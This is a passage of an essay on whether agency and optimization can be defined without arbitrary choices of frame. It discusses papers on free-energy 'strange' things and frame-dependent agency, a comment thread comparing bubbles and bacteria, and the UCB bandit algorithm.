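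It is less clear that this excludes the stone. The stone is inert if heat passes only inward, as in the example above, but a real stone also gives heat back to the water. If we divide its surface into an outer layer that touches the water and an inner layer that touches the core, the outer layer is sensory, the inner one is active, and the stone seems to be an active thing. The next category doesn't exclude it either. An active thing is "conservative" if its random fluctuations are negligible, which the paper suggests may be true of all large objects. Conservative things look as if they have purposes.

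The last category, "strange" things, is narrower. A strange thing's active states affect its internal states only through its senses, so the internal states have to infer the thing's own actions as well as the outside world. For example, the paper describes a fish that appears to an observer to be hunting for food. The fish believes that the water just happens to carry it toward food, and its movements make this belief come true.

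The stone isn't strange, however many layers we divide it into, because if the core can warm a layer directly, that layer can also warm the core. A thermostat does seem to qualify as strange, because its switch affects its electronics only by changing the temperature of the room, which the sensor then detects. So the theory can distinguish the thermostat from the stone, but the distinction depends on a one-way path from sensing to acting, which is close to the older requirement of feedback, and not on minimizing free energy.

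The paper also says that a thermostat has only a weak kind of sentience from the perspective of something with a richer model of it, such as a person. It suggests that experiments might show where molecules, mice and people belong in the hierarchy. But it treats internal states as unobservable by definition, and so claims only that a thing looks as if it makes inferences. That claim does little to help Filan, who has the program's code and wants to know what is happening inside the program.

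### Four choices behind the word "agent"

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that any judgment about agency depends on a reference frame, a set of choices that the observer makes. Under the definition it uses, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue it. The paper claims that each of these four conditions requires an arbitrary choice.

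The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example of the difficulty with boundaries. We may count a stick in a person's hand as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, for a neural network that learns to act, we could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. The best available policy can differ between the two. The paper concedes that this might be a question about which system we mean, and says its argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone.

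A bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of its movement, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. We need a causal graph to make this distinction exact, and the choice of variables can change the answer, as it did for the thermometer and its blueprint.

Goals raise the problem of trivial targets again. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Occam's razor would exclude some of these goals, but the observer has to decide to use it.

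The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to. For example, the earlier program that always moves toward the cheese is adaptive only if giving a new response to a new input counts as adaptation.

These examples show that someone has to choose, but not that the choice is arbitrary. Doctors have to choose a temperature at which to diagnose a fever, and 38 degrees may be no better than 37.9, but 45 would miss every patient. The paper acknowledges that it has no formal definition of a frame and no proof, and that it's unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. It also claims only that two plausible frames sometimes give different answers about the source of action. An agent has to meet all four conditions in the same frame, and a stone might fail at least one of them in every plausible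 frame, in which case it would not be an agent, whoever described it.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) looks for a necessary condition for agency in how a system itself processes information. The system must transform the information it receives in a way that nobody can reverse, and this transformation must be able to change over time. A thermostat meets the first requirement, because nobody can work out the exact temperature from the signal "on", but it fails the second because its rule is fixed. We still have to decide what counts as a change of rule.

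### Bubbles in boiling water

A more radical view is that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who describe them. One commenter on Filan's post defended it by comparing bacteria with bubbles in boiling water. Bacteria move toward sugar, grow, divide and eventually die. Bubbles form, move toward lower pressure, grow, split, sometimes merge, and disappear at the surface. Described from the outside, the two are almost the same, yet few people would keep the stove on to save the bubbles. The commenter thought this was because we know how bubbles work and can make more at will. If we understood worms equally well, their movements might seem no more purposeful than those of bubbles.

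Filan replied that he could fully understand something that runs the UCB algorithm, and reproduce it at will, and it would still seem to him to be an optimization algorithm. UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", is a method for choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. It gives each machine a score and picks the highest. In a common version, the score is the machine's average payout so far plus

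√(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the total number of pulls and *n* is the number of pulls on that machine. Suppose that after 100 pulls, one machine has paid an average of 0.6 over 90 pulls and another has paid 0.5 over 10. Their scores are 0.92 and 1.46, so the program tries the second. If the second keeps paying less, its bonus shrinks and the program goes back to the first.

This procedure leads the program to use the better machine most of the time, so we have reason to call the program an optimizer even though we understand it completely. The bubbles show that ignorance can make something look alive, but not that every appearance of purpose comes from ignorance. Anyone who reads the code can see that past payouts determine the next pull, even if they never think of the program as wanting anything. This is evidence against the objection that Filan is only reporting how the algorithm seems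 to him.

The bubbles remain a borderline case. Another commenter proposed that an optimizer must sense the state of some system, have at least two options that affect it, and use what it senses to select among them in a way that serves an objective. A bottle cap doesn't qualify because it senses nothing and has only one option. A bubble qualifies only if we say that it had the option of moving in another direction, and the commenter was content to leave that vague.

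Similar doubts arise if optimizing means pushing the world into improbable states. *[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* asks whether an asteroid optimizes for a collision that astronomers predicted years in advance. One reply was that the collision would not have happened without the asteroid. This answer doesn't depend on whether anyone was surprised, but it makes the asteroid an optimizer.

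### What velocity can and can't excuse

Dependence on a frame is not always a problem. A passenger who walks forward at 1 meter per second in a train moving at 30 has a speed of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Neither number is more correct, but each is a fact once we name the frame, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. Everyone also agrees that the passenger is moving relative to the seats.

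Many of the choices in a definition of an optimizer could be harmless in this way. The number of bits we assign to a droplet's size depends on whether we spread probability evenly over radius or volume, but we can state which we used and calculate the number for the other. Or suppose we agree to test thermostats by turning the dial down to 18 degrees. A working thermostat lets the room cool to 18, and the broken one keeps it at 20. Everyone who uses this test will get the same result, even if they disagree about what "goal" means.

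The dependence becomes harmful when the describer can change the frame to suit each object. If a physicist always measures an object's speed relative to the object itself, every speed is zero, and "at rest" no longer distinguishes one object from another. Likewise, an observer who can choose a new goal for each object after watching what it does can call anything an optimizer. To prevent this, we have to fix the frame before watching and apply the same one to the stone, the thermostat and the chess program.

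Physicists also know which facts stay the same in every frame, such as the passenger's movement relative to the seats. A few facts about optimizers may also hold in every frame. For example, the stone isn't "strange" under any division into layers, and a record of a million leaves is far longer than the word "left" in any ordinary language. But without a formal definition of a frame, nobody can say in general which judgments about optimizers would stay the same.
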